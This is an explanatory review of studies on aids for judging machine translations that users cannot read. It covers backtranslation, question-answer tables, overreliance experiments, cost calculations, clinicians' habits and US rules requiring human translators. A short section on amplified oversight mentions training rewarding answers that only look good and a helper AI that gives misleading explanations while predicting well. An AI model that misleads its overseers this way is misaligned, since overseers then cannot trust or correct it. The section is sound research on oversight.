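The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, 50-by-50-square mazes. A path written out in words ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, presumably because tracing it took too much work. In another version, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

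So people can receive a verdict without over-relying on it if mistakes are easy to see. Ease of checking could explain the translation results at least as well as agency does. The sender can't check a highlight on a Spanish word, and an explanation in English makes claims about Spanish text that the sender can't read. With a backtranslation, the sender only has to compare two English sentences.

The blue path also resembles the blue answers that marked mismatches in the question-answer tables. But the path turned blue only when the AI had made a mistake, whereas an answer in a table may be blue because of a harmless synonym or an error in the backtranslation. A sender who learns to treat blue as a sign of a mistake would hold back some good messages.

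### Evidence and verdicts from the same AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) came closest to directly comparing evidence with verdicts. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by the chatbot Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a rating with a confidence score. Because one system produced all of this, the researchers could show raters some parts and hide others. They tested ten forms of assistance.

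They tested the assistance on sentences where the AI had low confidence. The full set of 1,918 sentences contained 280 of these. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and unaided people on 71.3%, counting the majority answer when several people rated a sentence. Showing people the AI's ratings, explanations and confidence led them to rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

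This is better evidence for withholding verdicts than anything in the translation studies, with two qualifications. First, the quotations came from independent websites, while a backtranslation comes from software that can hide the error the sender is looking for. Second, as the raters gained practice, the search results stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance made the raters' judgments worse. The translation experiment could not have revealed such a change because each person judged 20 sentences in one sitting.

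An aid can also narrow the user's options without choosing for them. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working on 122 questions that were difficult for an AI saw its two most likely answers. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On the 76 it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, but the two answers at least didn't seem to mislead them.

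Developers who do give a verdict can try to make users more wary of it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions, after one of five introductions. Only the introduction demonstrating that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could drastically change the result reliably brought people's trust in individual assessments closer to the AI's real performance. People's trust didn't become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases. The study measured ratings of trust, so it doesn't show whether the warning would lead to better decisions. A translation app might give a similar warning by showing users a missing "not" that its own error checker didn't flag.

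### What the translation experiment could not separate

Ki and colleagues compared four realistic aids, which helps anyone choosing between them. But the aids differed in several ways besides how explicit they were.

| Aid | Language of display | Content | Software | Assessment included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Spanish | 1.4 marked spans on average | xCOMET-XXL | Yes, by colour |
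| Model-written explanation | English | 46 words on average | Llama 3 70B | Yes, in words |
| Backtranslation | English | The whole message | Google Translate | No |
| Question-answer table | English | 2.7 questions on average, each with two answers | Llama 3 70B and Google Translate | Partly, by colour |

The poor result for highlights counts against explicit feedback, but it may only show that people need feedback in a language they can read. Explanations are a fairer test of explicit feedback, though they gave senders a model's opinion of the Spanish message rather than its content, which the table and the backtranslation provided. An explanation that also translated the Spanish back into English might have done as well as either.

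The aids also relied on different software, so they could fail on different sentences. Failing on an obvious error does less damage than failing on a subtle one.

The tables performed best among the types of implicit feedback, but their colours are partly a verdict, and some participants specifically mentioned the colours as helpful. Every table shown had colours, so the colours may explain some of the tables' success.

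Most importantly, the researchers neither varied nor measured agency. Every group kept control of the final decision, and participants were not asked afterwards how much control they felt they had. The sender's knowledge of the context could not have mattered either, because the imaginary neighbour and the right answers were the same for all participants.

### An experiment that would isolate agency

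A better test would use one set of questions and answers in English and divide participants into four groups. The first would see the answers in plain black text, the second would see them with the mismatches in colour, the third would see them with a written verdict, and the fourth would see only the verdict. The researchers would separately control how often the verdict was right and how often the answers revealed the error. Comparing the first and third groups would show what a verdict adds to the same evidence.

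The effect of choosing one's own evidence needs a separate comparison, because people who choose usually also see different evidence. Two more groups could be paired, with one person from each group in every pair. One would pick three questions from a list of ten, and the other would see the same questions and answers without choosing them. If choosing itself helps, the people who chose should make better decisions. Both would also rate how much control they felt they had.

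A study could test whether senders use context well by giving some of them a fact the software lacks, such as the neighbour's liver disease, in cases where that fact changes the right decision.

Researchers would need about 70 people per group, rather than 18, to detect a difference of seven percentage points, roughly the gap between tables and explanations. To detect a difference of five points, they would need about 135 per group. These estimates are for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and assume that individual scores vary as much as they did in the Spanish experiment.

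### When the judge is better than the user

The strength of the case for user judgment depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose an aid gives a verdict of "send" or "hold back", and the sender can override it. The accuracy of the final decisions is

*a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *w*

where *a* is the accuracy of the verdicts, *r* is the share of right verdicts that the sender overrides, and *w* is the share of wrong verdicts that the sender overrides. Letting the sender decide improves on the verdicts only if *w* ÷ *r* is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). With verdicts that are right 95% of the time, the sender would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong verdict as a right one.

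The next table shows the results for a fairly discerning sender, who overrides half of the wrong verdicts and a tenth of the right ones.

| Accuracy of the verdicts | Accuracy if the sender always follows them | Accuracy if the sender can override them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 86% |
| 95% | 95% | 88% |

A sender with any ability to tell good advice from bad can improve on verdicts that are right only half the time, as in the top row, but the same sender's corrections do more harm than good when the verdicts are right 90% of the time. The Spanish experiment tested only one version of each aid, so it can't show whether leaving the interpretation to senders would do harm if a much better judge were available.

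The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues shows what that harm can look like. Over all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%, so leaving every decision to one unaided person would have added about 13 errors per 100 sentences. Accuracy was highest when the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and people decided the rest. It reached 89.3% when people worked unaided and 91.3% when they had the search evidence.

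The same division of work may not suit translation. It worked because people did better than the AI on sentences where the AI had low confidence, and they could read those sentences and look things up. Without help, senders in the Spanish experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance of spotting a bad translation. Unless the evidence helps them judge translations better than the model does when it is uncertain, a doubtful message should go to someone bilingual.

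There are also reasons unrelated to accuracy to leave the decision with the user. A doctor is responsible for what a patient receives, and people may want the last word on their own messages even if that means a few more mistakes. But a system can still give them a verdict, as long as they can overrule it.

### Overseeing AI that people cannot judge directly

Someone sending a translation they can't read is in much the same position as anyone who must approve AI output they can't assess, such as a long proof or an unfamiliar program. The problem also affects AI training, because many systems learn from people's ratings. If raters can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good, training may reward the wrong one. Jain and colleagues work on "amplified oversight", the use of AI to help people supervise AI, including systems that may surpass human experts.

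One review describes the results so far as promising but mixed. In one study it cites, an AI critic did better than individual people at its task, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. Another method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. According to the review, debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

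A thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI do what people intend, presents an extreme version of the sender's problem. A model is trained on vast amounts of English and Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*, but on no translations between them, and nobody speaks both. The model may well have learned enough to translate, but people can't reward it for accurate translations because they can't recognise them.

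Debate doesn't easily solve this. If one AI says a Klingon word means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success", the evidence is faint hints scattered over thousands of sentences. To weigh any hint, the judge would have to understand the rest of the sentence, and those words may be just as disputed. One tentative idea is to have an AI helper explain Klingon words to people, then test whether the explanations help them predict what comes next in real Klingon texts. That would at least reward explanations for fitting the language, not just for sounding convincing. It would still depend on ruling out a helper that predicts well but gives misleading explanations.

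Backtranslation can't guarantee that a translation is correct. If a model used the Klingon word for "left" to mean "right" when translating in both directions, the backtranslation would match the original English even though the Klingon was wrong. Evidence in the user's own language is therefore only as reliable as the process that produces it, with or without a verdict.

Researchers can measure how often that process fails for Spanish, because bilingual people can check a sample of the translations and see which errors the aid missed. Nobody can do this for Klingon, or for work beyond any human expert. Overseers can still test their methods on problems where someone else knows the answer. The Spanish experiment did this by recruiting people who knew little or no Spanish and comparing their decisions with those of bilingual annotators. But such tests can't establish whether a method that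 works on those problems will keep working when nobody knows the answer.

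## What changes when the user is the reader, or the translation is of speech?

Unlike the sender, the imaginary neighbour in the Spanish experiment could read "Tome este medicamento con alcohol" but could not tell that the English meant the opposite. Ki and colleagues did not test people in this position, but they outline how each aid would have to change to help readers.

| Aid | What the English-speaking sender sees | What a Spanish-speaking reader would see |
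|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | Marks on Spanish words | The same marks |
| Model-written explanation | An assessment in English | An assessment in Spanish |
| Backtranslation | English text to compare with the original | Nothing useful, as both texts are in English |
| Question-answer table | Questions and answers in English | Questions and answers in Spanish |

Highlights gain the most when the user is the reader. A Spanish speaker who sees "Tome" in red knows that the doubt is about taking the medicine, and can ask a pharmacist. In the museum experiment by Xiao and colleagues, visitors who didn't know Spanish missed even errors that were visible in the English. A mark on "girls in glasses" would at least have warned them not to choose a photograph based on those words. But a reader still can't tell what the marked words should have been, and a highlighter misses just as many errors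 whoever the user is.

Even if an explanation were in Spanish, the reader couldn't check its claims about the English text. With a backtranslation, the reader might notice that "Do not" appears in only one of the two English texts, but a harmless rewording would look just as suspicious.

The question-answer table needs a second Spanish text to compare with the translation. Ki and colleagues suggest a backtranslated version of the source. If software made this by translating the Spanish into English and back, both Spanish texts would probably contain the same error and the answers would match. A fresh translation of the original English by a different system would be more useful. If it began "No tome", the answer to "Can you take this medicine with alcohol?" would be "Sí" in the first translation and "No" in the new one. The reader would know that one translation was wrong, though not which.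 Two systems can make the same mistake, for example by both translating "hold" in "Hold the kidney medicine" as "keep".

### A game with a price on corrections

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested highlights on people who could read the marked words. The 45 participants, most of them proficient in English, were given 16 short passages of spoken French. They could play the audio and read an English translation by Whisper, a widely used speech system. For each sentence, they either accepted Whisper's translation or requested a professional one.

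A language model, not the participants, answered a multiple-choice question about each passage using the final English text, so participants couldn't rely on general knowledge. The model answered all 16 questions correctly when given correct translations of the whole passages, but got 11 wrong when given the machine translations.

Participants earned points when the model was right, but fewer if they had requested more retranslations:

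points for a right answer = 12 × (1 − sentences retranslated ÷ sentences in the passage)

The penalty for a wrong answer was six points. In a four-sentence passage with one harmful error, retranslating only the bad sentence earned nine points. Retranslating the bad sentence and one good one earned six, and retranslating all four earned nothing.

Accuracy and score can therefore diverge widely. Someone who had every sentence retranslated would have an accuracy of 100% but a score of zero, and someone who accepted everything would have an accuracy of 31% and a score of −6.

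Fifteen people played without an aid, 15 saw highlights on the English, and 15 saw Whisper's transcript of the French. The last column below is calculated from the accuracy and the score.

| Aid | Accuracy | Final score | Average share of passage retranslated, for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.87 | 35% |
| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.80 | 38% |
| Error highlights | 70.0% | 38.53 | 50% |

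People with highlights often sent any marked sentence for retranslation. This gave them about one more right answer each than people without an aid, which saved them about five points in penalties. But they earned 67 points from their right answers, compared with 81 for people without an aid, because they lost points by requesting so many retranslations.

Han and colleagues conclude that highlights encourage over-reliance. That fairly describes people's behaviour, but the low score for highlights also depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If everyone had made the same choices, highlights would have scored better than no aid with a penalty above about 16 points, and better than transcripts too with a penalty above about 41. People would probably have requested more retranslations at those penalties, so the exact figures mean little. But the six-point penalty equals the deduction for retranslating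 two sentences in a four-sentence passage, which is far too low for a mistake about medicine.

The overall scores also hide large differences between people with different levels of French. The number of people in each group is in brackets.

| Level of French | No aid | French transcript | Error highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 39.60 (5) | 34.00 (4) | 41.75 (4) |
| Intermediate | 30.00 (5) | 56.67 (6) | 34.14 (7) |
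| Fluent | 71.00 (5) | 54.20 (5) | 43.00 (4) |

Only the fluent speakers scored lower with highlights than without an aid. They could judge the translation by listening to the French, and Han and colleagues suggest that those with a transcript may have listened less. People with basic French, who most resemble a reader with no knowledge of the source language, had their highest average score with highlights. That lead is about two points and is based on four people, so it could easily be chance.

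Transcripts' overall lead over no aid is just as fragile. It is a total of 44 points across 15 people, so one bad game could have erased it. The researchers found a clear advantage for transcripts among intermediate speakers, but they were comparing six people with five.

The highlights were also better than an app could provide, because they came from xCOMET, which had a correct English version of each passage to compare with the machine's English. A real reader's app would have only the recording and what the software produced from it.

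### Who learned from practice

Han and colleagues also used the game to test whether people learn where a translation system fails, by tracking how far each participant fell short of the best possible reward on each question. Fluent and intermediate French speakers came closer to the best reward as they played. Intermediate speakers improved fastest, perhaps because fluent speakers did well from the start. People with basic French fell further short of it. They tended to have more sentences retranslated to avoid the penalty, without getting better at picking the right ones.

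Participants learned most readily from English that was incomplete or unnatural, and from French that was noisy or contained similar-sounding words. They were much slower to learn that the system did worse on sports than on science, even though they knew the passages would be about one or the other. When asked afterwards what they had learned to look for, they most often mentioned unnaturally literal translations. This kind of practice would not help people catch a mistranslation such as "Take this medicine with alcohol", because it is natural English.

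The link between French and learning comes partly from how the groups were formed. Han and colleagues started from participants' own ratings of their French, then moved some people up or down according to how closely their judgments of translation quality matched xCOMET's scores. Someone with decent French who was poor at judging translations could therefore be placed in a lower group, and would likely also learn less in a game about judging translations.

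Even so, the result fits the museum experiment, where comparing the two texts did not help visitors who didn't know Spanish well. Readers using an app would have even less to learn from, because they may never find out which translations were wrong.

### Errors in what the software hears

Speech adds a source of error, because the software can recognize the speaker's words incorrectly. In *Wearable Real‐Time Translation in Rhinology*, Anisman, Pudik and colleagues (2026) tested the live translation in Apple's AirPods and Meta's AI glasses at mock appointments with a nose specialist. "Liver disease" became "liberty disease". In one severe error, the device missed the word "not", which reversed an instruction.

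Such errors were rare under the study's ideal conditions. Medical interpreters found clinically significant errors in two of 116 sentences with the AirPods in Spanish, seven of 116 with the glasses in Spanish, and nine of 91 with the AirPods in Mandarin.

Real speech is harder to translate. Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues (2026), in *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, took 14 segments from recordings of doctors talking to patients, including hesitations and "um"s. Google Translate's voice mode and qualified interpreters each translated the segments into six languages. A clinician found clinically significant errors in 33.3% of the app's translations and 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese but 42.9% in Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili. The segments averaged almost 80 words, so these rates can't be compared with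 rates per sentence. The interpreters worked from the original recordings, while the app translated a researcher's reading of the words.

An aid that relies on the software's transcript can miss errors in speech recognition. Suppose a doctor says "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" and the software transcribes it as "Take this medicine with alcohol." The Spanish "Tome este medicamento con alcohol" is a faithful translation of that transcript. A highlighter that compares the transcript with the translation would find no error to mark, and a question-answer table based on the transcript would give matching answers. The doctor could still catch the error by reading the English transcript or a backtranslation and comparing it with what they meant to say. In the French game, however, the transcript was in the language participants knew less well.

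In *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors*, Macháček, Züfle and Klejch (2026) measured how well software can highlight errors in translated speech. They compared a smaller version of xCOMET, working from automatic transcripts, with Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that can also process audio. About half of the errors that human annotators marked involved misheard words. Qwen was better at finding these errors, and xCOMET was better at finding errors that arose in translation.

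Neither was close to human performance. From English into Czech, xCOMET's marks had an F1 of 39% against the annotator's, while the same annotator's second attempt a month later reached 72%. Into Hebrew, xCOMET marked almost nothing and had an F1 of 2%. A correct transcript raised that to 14%, but changed the results for the other language pairs by two percentage points at most. The test covered only two recordings, with one annotator per language, but it suggests that a correct transcript of the original speech does not help a highlighter much in well-resourced languages. In the French game, however, xCOMET had the correct English, which is much closer to having the answer than a transcript is.

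Even a perfect transcript can lose meaning that the speaker's voice conveyed. "Don't stop taking the tablets" and "Don't. Stop taking the tablets" contain the same words, and only the pause distinguishes them. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested quality estimation models on pairs of translations in which only one fitted the speaker's stress, intonation or pauses. Existing models performed at or barely above chance, even when given the recording. Training new models on speech did not solve the problem.

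### Telling senders what the reader understood

In the studies of written messages, senders never found out how a reader had understood the translation. *OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) gave its senders that information. Its 174 senders were White Americans, Black Americans and Hindi speakers who were proficient in English. Each recorded requests of roughly 40 to 60 words, such as a description of symptoms to a pharmacist or a question about a hotel booking. One of four speech translation systems translated each recording into written Portuguese.

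A native speaker of Portuguese then answered up to ten questions about the request, using only the translation. A bilingual checker marked the answers and scored the translation from 0 to 100. The final data included 60 readers, 69 checkers and 1,738 translated requests.

Senders rated each translation twice, first when they had only the Portuguese text, which they could not read, and again after seeing the reader's answers and the checker's assessment. Each time, they rated how satisfied they were with the translation, how much they trusted it and whether they would use it in real life. Attanasio and colleagues averaged the three ratings into a usability score from 1 to 5.

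| Senders | Usability before | Usability after | Translations rated 4 or higher after |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Americans | 4.06 | 3.87 | 66% |
| Black Americans | 3.68 | 3.48 | 49% |
| Hindi speakers | 3.76 | 3.35 | 43% |

All three groups were too optimistic at first. Their ratings also became more spread out, as one would expect if senders could now tell good translations from bad ones. The Hindi speakers' ratings fell about twice as much as the others', probably because their translations were worse. The checkers scored the Hindi speakers' translations almost 14 points lower than the White Americans', after allowing for differences such as the system and the topic. A sender who cannot read Portuguese could not tell that the software had handled their accent poorly.

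Attanasio and colleagues then tested which measures of quality best predicted the senders' final usability ratings. The share of questions the reader answered correctly correlated with those ratings at 0.63, the checker's overall score at 0.56, and automatic scores, including xCOMET's, at 0.42 to 0.49. The automatic scores were especially poor at separating more usable translations from less usable ones when quality was already high.

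This comparison favours the two human measures, because senders had seen both of them, but not the automatic scores, before giving their final ratings. The comparison between the two human measures is fairer, and the questions did better than the overall score. This supports the idea behind question-answer tables. It doesn't support the automatic version, because here a person answered the questions from the Portuguese itself, so no backtranslation could hide an error, and a bilingual person marked the answers.

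The usability score also measures what senders thought of a translation, not whether it was safe to use. Among translations that senders rated 4 or higher, readers answered an average of 91% of the questions correctly, a figure Attanasio and colleagues suggest as a practical benchmark for deploying a system. With ten questions per request, that allows an average of nearly one wrong answer per request, which could concern an allergy as easily as a check-in time. The senders were also reading prepared text aloud in quiet places, so ordinary conversation would probably produce worse translations.

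## Which aid suits which situation, and when is none enough?

In the Spanish experiment, half of the translations needed review. People who use machine translation every day see far fewer bad translations, at least in widely spoken languages. In the 2019 hospital study, for example, 2% of the Spanish sentences had a potentially harmful error. When errors are that rare, most of the messages a sender holds back will have been translated well, so false alarms matter much more than they did in the experiment.

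Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sentences are harmful. Suppose also that senders judge harmful and harmless sentences as accurately as participants in the study by Ki and colleagues judged bad and good ones, and that a bilingual person checks every sentence the senders hold back.

| Aid | Harmful sentences caught (of 20) | Good sentences held back (of 980) | Checks per harmful sentence caught |
|---|---|---|---|
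| None | 10 | 262 | 27 |
| Error highlights | 11 | 242 | 23 |
| Model-written explanation | 14 | 285 | 22 |
| Backtranslation | 12 | 191 | 16 |
| Question-answer table | 14 | 149 | 12 |

Senders with question-answer tables would catch 14 of the harmful sentences with 163 checks. Senders with explanations would catch just as many but use 299 checks, more than senders with no aid. With tables, six harmful sentences would still go out, and about 11 of every 12 checks would turn out unnecessary.

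These figures illustrate the trade-off, but they don't predict what would happen in real use. On average, half the translations in the experiment were bad. A sender who has seen 200 good translations in a row may stop looking closely, and would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. In addition, nearly all the errors in the experiment were artificial.

The order could also be due to chance. Based on the published 95% confidence intervals, people would hold back between 97 and 201 good translations with tables and between 133 and 249 with backtranslation. These ranges should be even wider, because they were calculated as if each person's answers were independent.

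### How much harm is a check worth?

The best choice depends on how many checks a sender would accept to prevent one harmful message. If that number is *k*, the total cost, measured in checks, is

total cost = *k* × harmful sentences sent + sentences checked

Sending everything unchecked costs 20*k*. Having everything checked costs 1,000 if the checker misses nothing. Using question-answer tables costs about 6.3*k* + 163. The next table gives the values of *k* for which each policy is cheapest.

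| Policy | All four aids available | No question-answer tables |
|---|---|---|
| Send everything unchecked | Below 12 | Below 16 |
| Use backtranslation | Never | 16 to 81 |
| Use explanations | Never | 81 to 110 |
| Use question-answer tables | 12 to 134 | Not available |
| Have everything checked | Above 134 | Above 110 |

Catching a mistranslation in a message about dinner plans is hardly worth 12 checks, so the sender may as well send it unchecked. An aid is useful when the stakes are moderate, as they might be when a tenant describes a broken boiler to a landlord. A wrong dose of an antibiotic is surely worse than 134 unnecessary checks, so someone bilingual should check every dosage instruction.

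Explanations are the best choice only in a narrow range of situations, and highlights never are. In the experiment, where half of the translations were bad, explanations became better than backtranslation once a miss did about twice as much harm as a false alarm. If only 2% of translations are bad, a miss has to do about 81 times as much harm, because explanations make people more cautious and almost all of the extra caution then applies to good messages.

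These limits change with the error rate. If 8% of sentences were harmful, as in the Chinese translations of 2019, tables would be the cheapest choice only for *k* between about 4 and 32. Above about 32, the sender should have everything checked. For a language like Somali, where the older system made an impactful error in nearly every section, sorting the translations first would help little.

Whether a message is worth checking also depends on how much time and money the check takes. A sender who sits next to a bilingual colleague can have messages checked that would not be important enough to justify paying an agency or waiting until Monday.

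### Time, computing and long documents

Ki and colleagues also recorded how long their software took to produce each aid for the 20 sentences.

| Aid | What the sender has to read, per sentence | Graphics processors | Time for 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 1.4 marked spans | 3 | 3 min 52 s |
| Model-written explanation | 46 words | 8 | 1 min 56 s |
| Backtranslation | The whole message again | None (online service) | 1 min 24 s |
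| Question-answer table | About 27 words of questions, plus two sets of answers | 8 | 3 min 48 s |

The aids add between 4 and 12 seconds per sentence. That delay hardly matters for a discharge instruction, but it would be awkward in a live conversation. Backtranslation is the quickest to produce and needs no special equipment. A table takes almost three times as long and may not improve decisions any more than backtranslation does. A sender with only an ordinary translation app therefore loses little by using backtranslation.

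This holds only for languages that the machine translates back into English well. In other languages, all four aids are less reliable. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (2025) points out that human translators are also scarce in the languages that machines translate poorly. The senders who most need a check therefore have the most trouble getting one.

Long documents are hard to check with any aid. If each sentence of a 50-sentence contract independently has a 2% chance of a harmful error, the contract has a 64% chance of containing at least one. A sender using question-answer tables would have to read more than 130 questions with two answers each. At the accuracy measured in the experiment, they would hold back about seven good sentences and still have a 27% chance of letting a harmful one through.

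Hardly any contract would pass such a test, so a sender cannot really use an aid to determine whether the whole document is safe, but can use it to choose which passages to show a translator first. Ki and colleagues allowed at most two sentences of explanation for each translation, which would leave out most of what matters in a contract. Aids that work sentence by sentence can also miss errors that appear only across a document, such as a legal term translated in two different ways.

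Confidential texts carry a further risk, because a sender who uses an online aid may be giving another company a copy. Biel reports that when Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, used a free online translation tool in 2017, contracts, dismissal letters and passwords became searchable on Google. For documents like these, a sender needs an aid that runs on their own computer or a translator bound by confidentiality.

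### Combining two aids

When Mehandru and colleagues asked the doctors in their hospital study how they would like to receive quality estimates, the doctors most often requested a simple signal of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter in medicine. No single aid provides all three.

One way to combine aids is to screen messages automatically and have the sender read a backtranslation only of those the software flags. Another is to apply both checks to every message and hold back any that fails either one. The next table compares the two approaches for the same 1,000 sentences. It assumes that the software wrongly flags a fifth of the good sentences and catches 82% of harmful errors, the share of severe errors that the best version of ORBIT found in Russian.

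| Rule | Harmful sentences caught (of 20) | Good sentences held back (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Backtranslation alone | 12 | 191 |
| Backtranslation of flagged sentences only | 10 | 38 |
| Hold back if either aid raises a doubt | 19 | 349 |

Screening with the software first saves about three-quarters of the checks, but it lets two more harmful sentences through than backtranslation alone. The software misses four of the 20 harmful sentences, and the sender approves six of the 16 it flags after reading the backtranslation. For medical instructions, a reassuring backtranslation should therefore not override the software's warning. Holding back a message if either aid indicates a possible error is the better of the two combinations when preventing one harmful message is worth more than about 38 checks.

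Both results depend on the optimistic assumption that the aids fail on different sentences. A sentence that causes one model to fail may well cause the other to fail too. People may also read a backtranslation differently once they know that software has flagged the message. They may find faults that aren't there, or they may look more carefully and catch real ones.

Neither Ki and colleagues nor Mehandru and colleagues tested a combination of aids with users, though both call for research on it. The tool in the shopping experiment sometimes showed several aids at once, but it didn't use one to decide when to show another. So far, then, only arithmetic supports either rule.

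### What clinicians do

Hospital staff have had to find their own ways of working with translations they cannot read. For *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings*, Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi (2022) interviewed 20 American physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives about how they communicate with patients who speak another language. All but one had used Google Translate to look up words in a language they partly spoke. Fewer had relied on it for a language they didn't know, and they generally saw this as a last resort.

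One family doctor used machine translation on early-morning rounds after waiting 15 minutes for a phone interpreter. Another used it to exchange typed messages with a patient on a Sunday, when no Russian interpreter was available. Such use is fairly common. In the later hospital study, about three in ten of the 65 doctors reported using Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month.

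The clinicians' rule resembles the calculation above. They were willing to use machine translation for simple questions, such as whether a patient was in pain or felt sick, but wanted an interpreter when a patient had to consent to surgery. Liability was part of the reason. A kidney specialist said of using the software for consent, "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate."

A check by an interpreter also took time that patients needed. Many clinicians said that working through an interpreter could double the length of a visit, and an obstetrician described patients who got 20 minutes when they should have had 40. This makes some clinicians reluctant to call an interpreter for one or two short questions.

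To reduce errors, clinicians used short, plain sentences without jargon, drew pictures and mimed. Some used backtranslation, but with human interpreters. After every two or three sentences, one obstetrician asked the interpreter to repeat in English what they had just told the patient. The obstetrician could immediately ask about anything odd, which someone reading a machine's backtranslation cannot do.

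They also used teach-back, in which patients explain in their own words what they understood. An orthopaedic surgeon ended every appointment by asking patients to describe what was going to happen. A family doctor who could not find an interpreter for Marshallese, the language of the Marshall Islands, mimed the plan and had the patient mime it back.

Teach-back can reveal errors that all four aids miss, because it tests the understanding of the person who will act on the message. Suppose the Spanish version of the medicine instruction has lost its "not" and the backtranslation has restored it. A patient who is asked how they will take the tablets might answer, "With a glass of wine at dinner." The doctor would then know something had gone wrong, whether the cause was the translation, the wording or the patient's reading.

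Teach-back has weaknesses too. Without an interpreter, a machine has to translate the patient's answer, and it may get that wrong as well. Clinicians said in interviews that many patients say "yes" to everything, especially to a doctor, so the doctor has to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". They also found it hard to tell whether the translation was wrong or the patient didn't know the medical terms. And a doctor can use teach-back only while the patient is there, so it doesn't help a relative who reads the leaflet at home.

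The interviews show what clinicians do, but not how well it works. Nobody counted the errors that teach-back caught or missed.

Sometimes a human check can itself do harm. One doctor treated a Russian-speaking woman who had learned during her pregnancy that she had HIV and didn't want anyone else to know. She refused an interpreter, so the doctor could not explain the drugs she was receiving during the birth or the blood tests her baby would need. In such a case, a machine translation with a backtranslation and careful teach-back may be better than saying nothing, even though an interpreter would be more accurate.

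Apps offer some support for these habits. By 2022, translation products had conversation modes, but Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi note that companies had not designed these for teach-back or clarifying questions. A user who wants to ask about part of an earlier translation may struggle to refer to it, because the app doesn't always translate a phrase the same way. The European Commission's translation service, eTranslation, lets users upload a glossary of preferred terms. A hospital with a similar tool could set the translation of a drug name in advance, but a glossary would not stop the system from dropping a "not".

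Another option is an app with a fixed list of phrases that professionals have translated in advance. It limits what people can say, but nobody has to judge the translation. Some patients and clinicians prefer this to open-ended machine translation. It suits routine questions about symptoms and medical history, and is especially attractive for languages that machines translate badly. One evaluation cited in the interview study found that a machine correctly translated only 45% of common medical phrases into two African languages. Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi propose combining the two in an app that uses a professional's translation whenever it has one and shows users which parts came from a machine.

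### Where the law requires a human translator

In American health care, a good result from an aid is often not enough. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination, including by national origin, in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation that implements it has a specific rule on machine translation, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3). The text in force in July 2026, in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if any of these conditions applies:

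- the text is critical to the person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains "complex, non-literal or technical language"

"Do not take this medicine with alcohol" meets the second condition, because a wrong translation could harm a patient. "Hold the kidney medicine" probably meets all three. A hospital cannot satisfy the rule with a quality score or a matching backtranslation, however reliable. It also cannot ask just any employee who speaks Spanish, because the rule requires the staff who do this work to be qualified.

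The same regulation lets an unqualified adult interpret temporarily if someone's safety is in imminent danger and no qualified interpreter is immediately available. Its paragraph on machine translation has no such exception. A doctor on early-morning rounds with nobody to call may therefore have no option that is both quick and clearly within the rules.

A recent court case left the translation rule, Section 92.201, in place. In October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 version of the regulation, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.201 is not among the affected provisions listed in a Federal Register notice (2026). HHS, the federal health department, announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on national origin.

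The regulation may still change. The Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump Administration Releases the Long Overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* reports that the department plans to propose a new rule under Section 1557. The government had not published the proposed text, but the advocacy group expected it to address sex discrimination, not translation.

Hospitals now have less official advice on how to comply, though the underlying laws and regulations still apply. According to the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law*, the Justice Department has withdrawn long-standing guidance on serving people with limited English. It has also taken down LEP.gov, a website that helped organisations plan language services and arrange translation contracts.

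Biel cites Directive 2010/64/EU, which entitles suspects and defendants in EU criminal proceedings to translations of critical documents such as charges, detention orders and judgments. Like the American rule, this protects people who may not be able to check the translation they depend on. But Biel describes a right to receive a translation, which is different from a duty to have machine output reviewed.

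ISO 20771, an international standard for legal translation, calls for translators with formal qualifications, substantial experience in legal translation and continuing training. In many countries, legal translators are also professionally, and in some cases legally, responsible for the quality of their work. A defendant who receives a mistranslated charge can then hold someone to account, which is not possible with a highlight or backtranslation alone.
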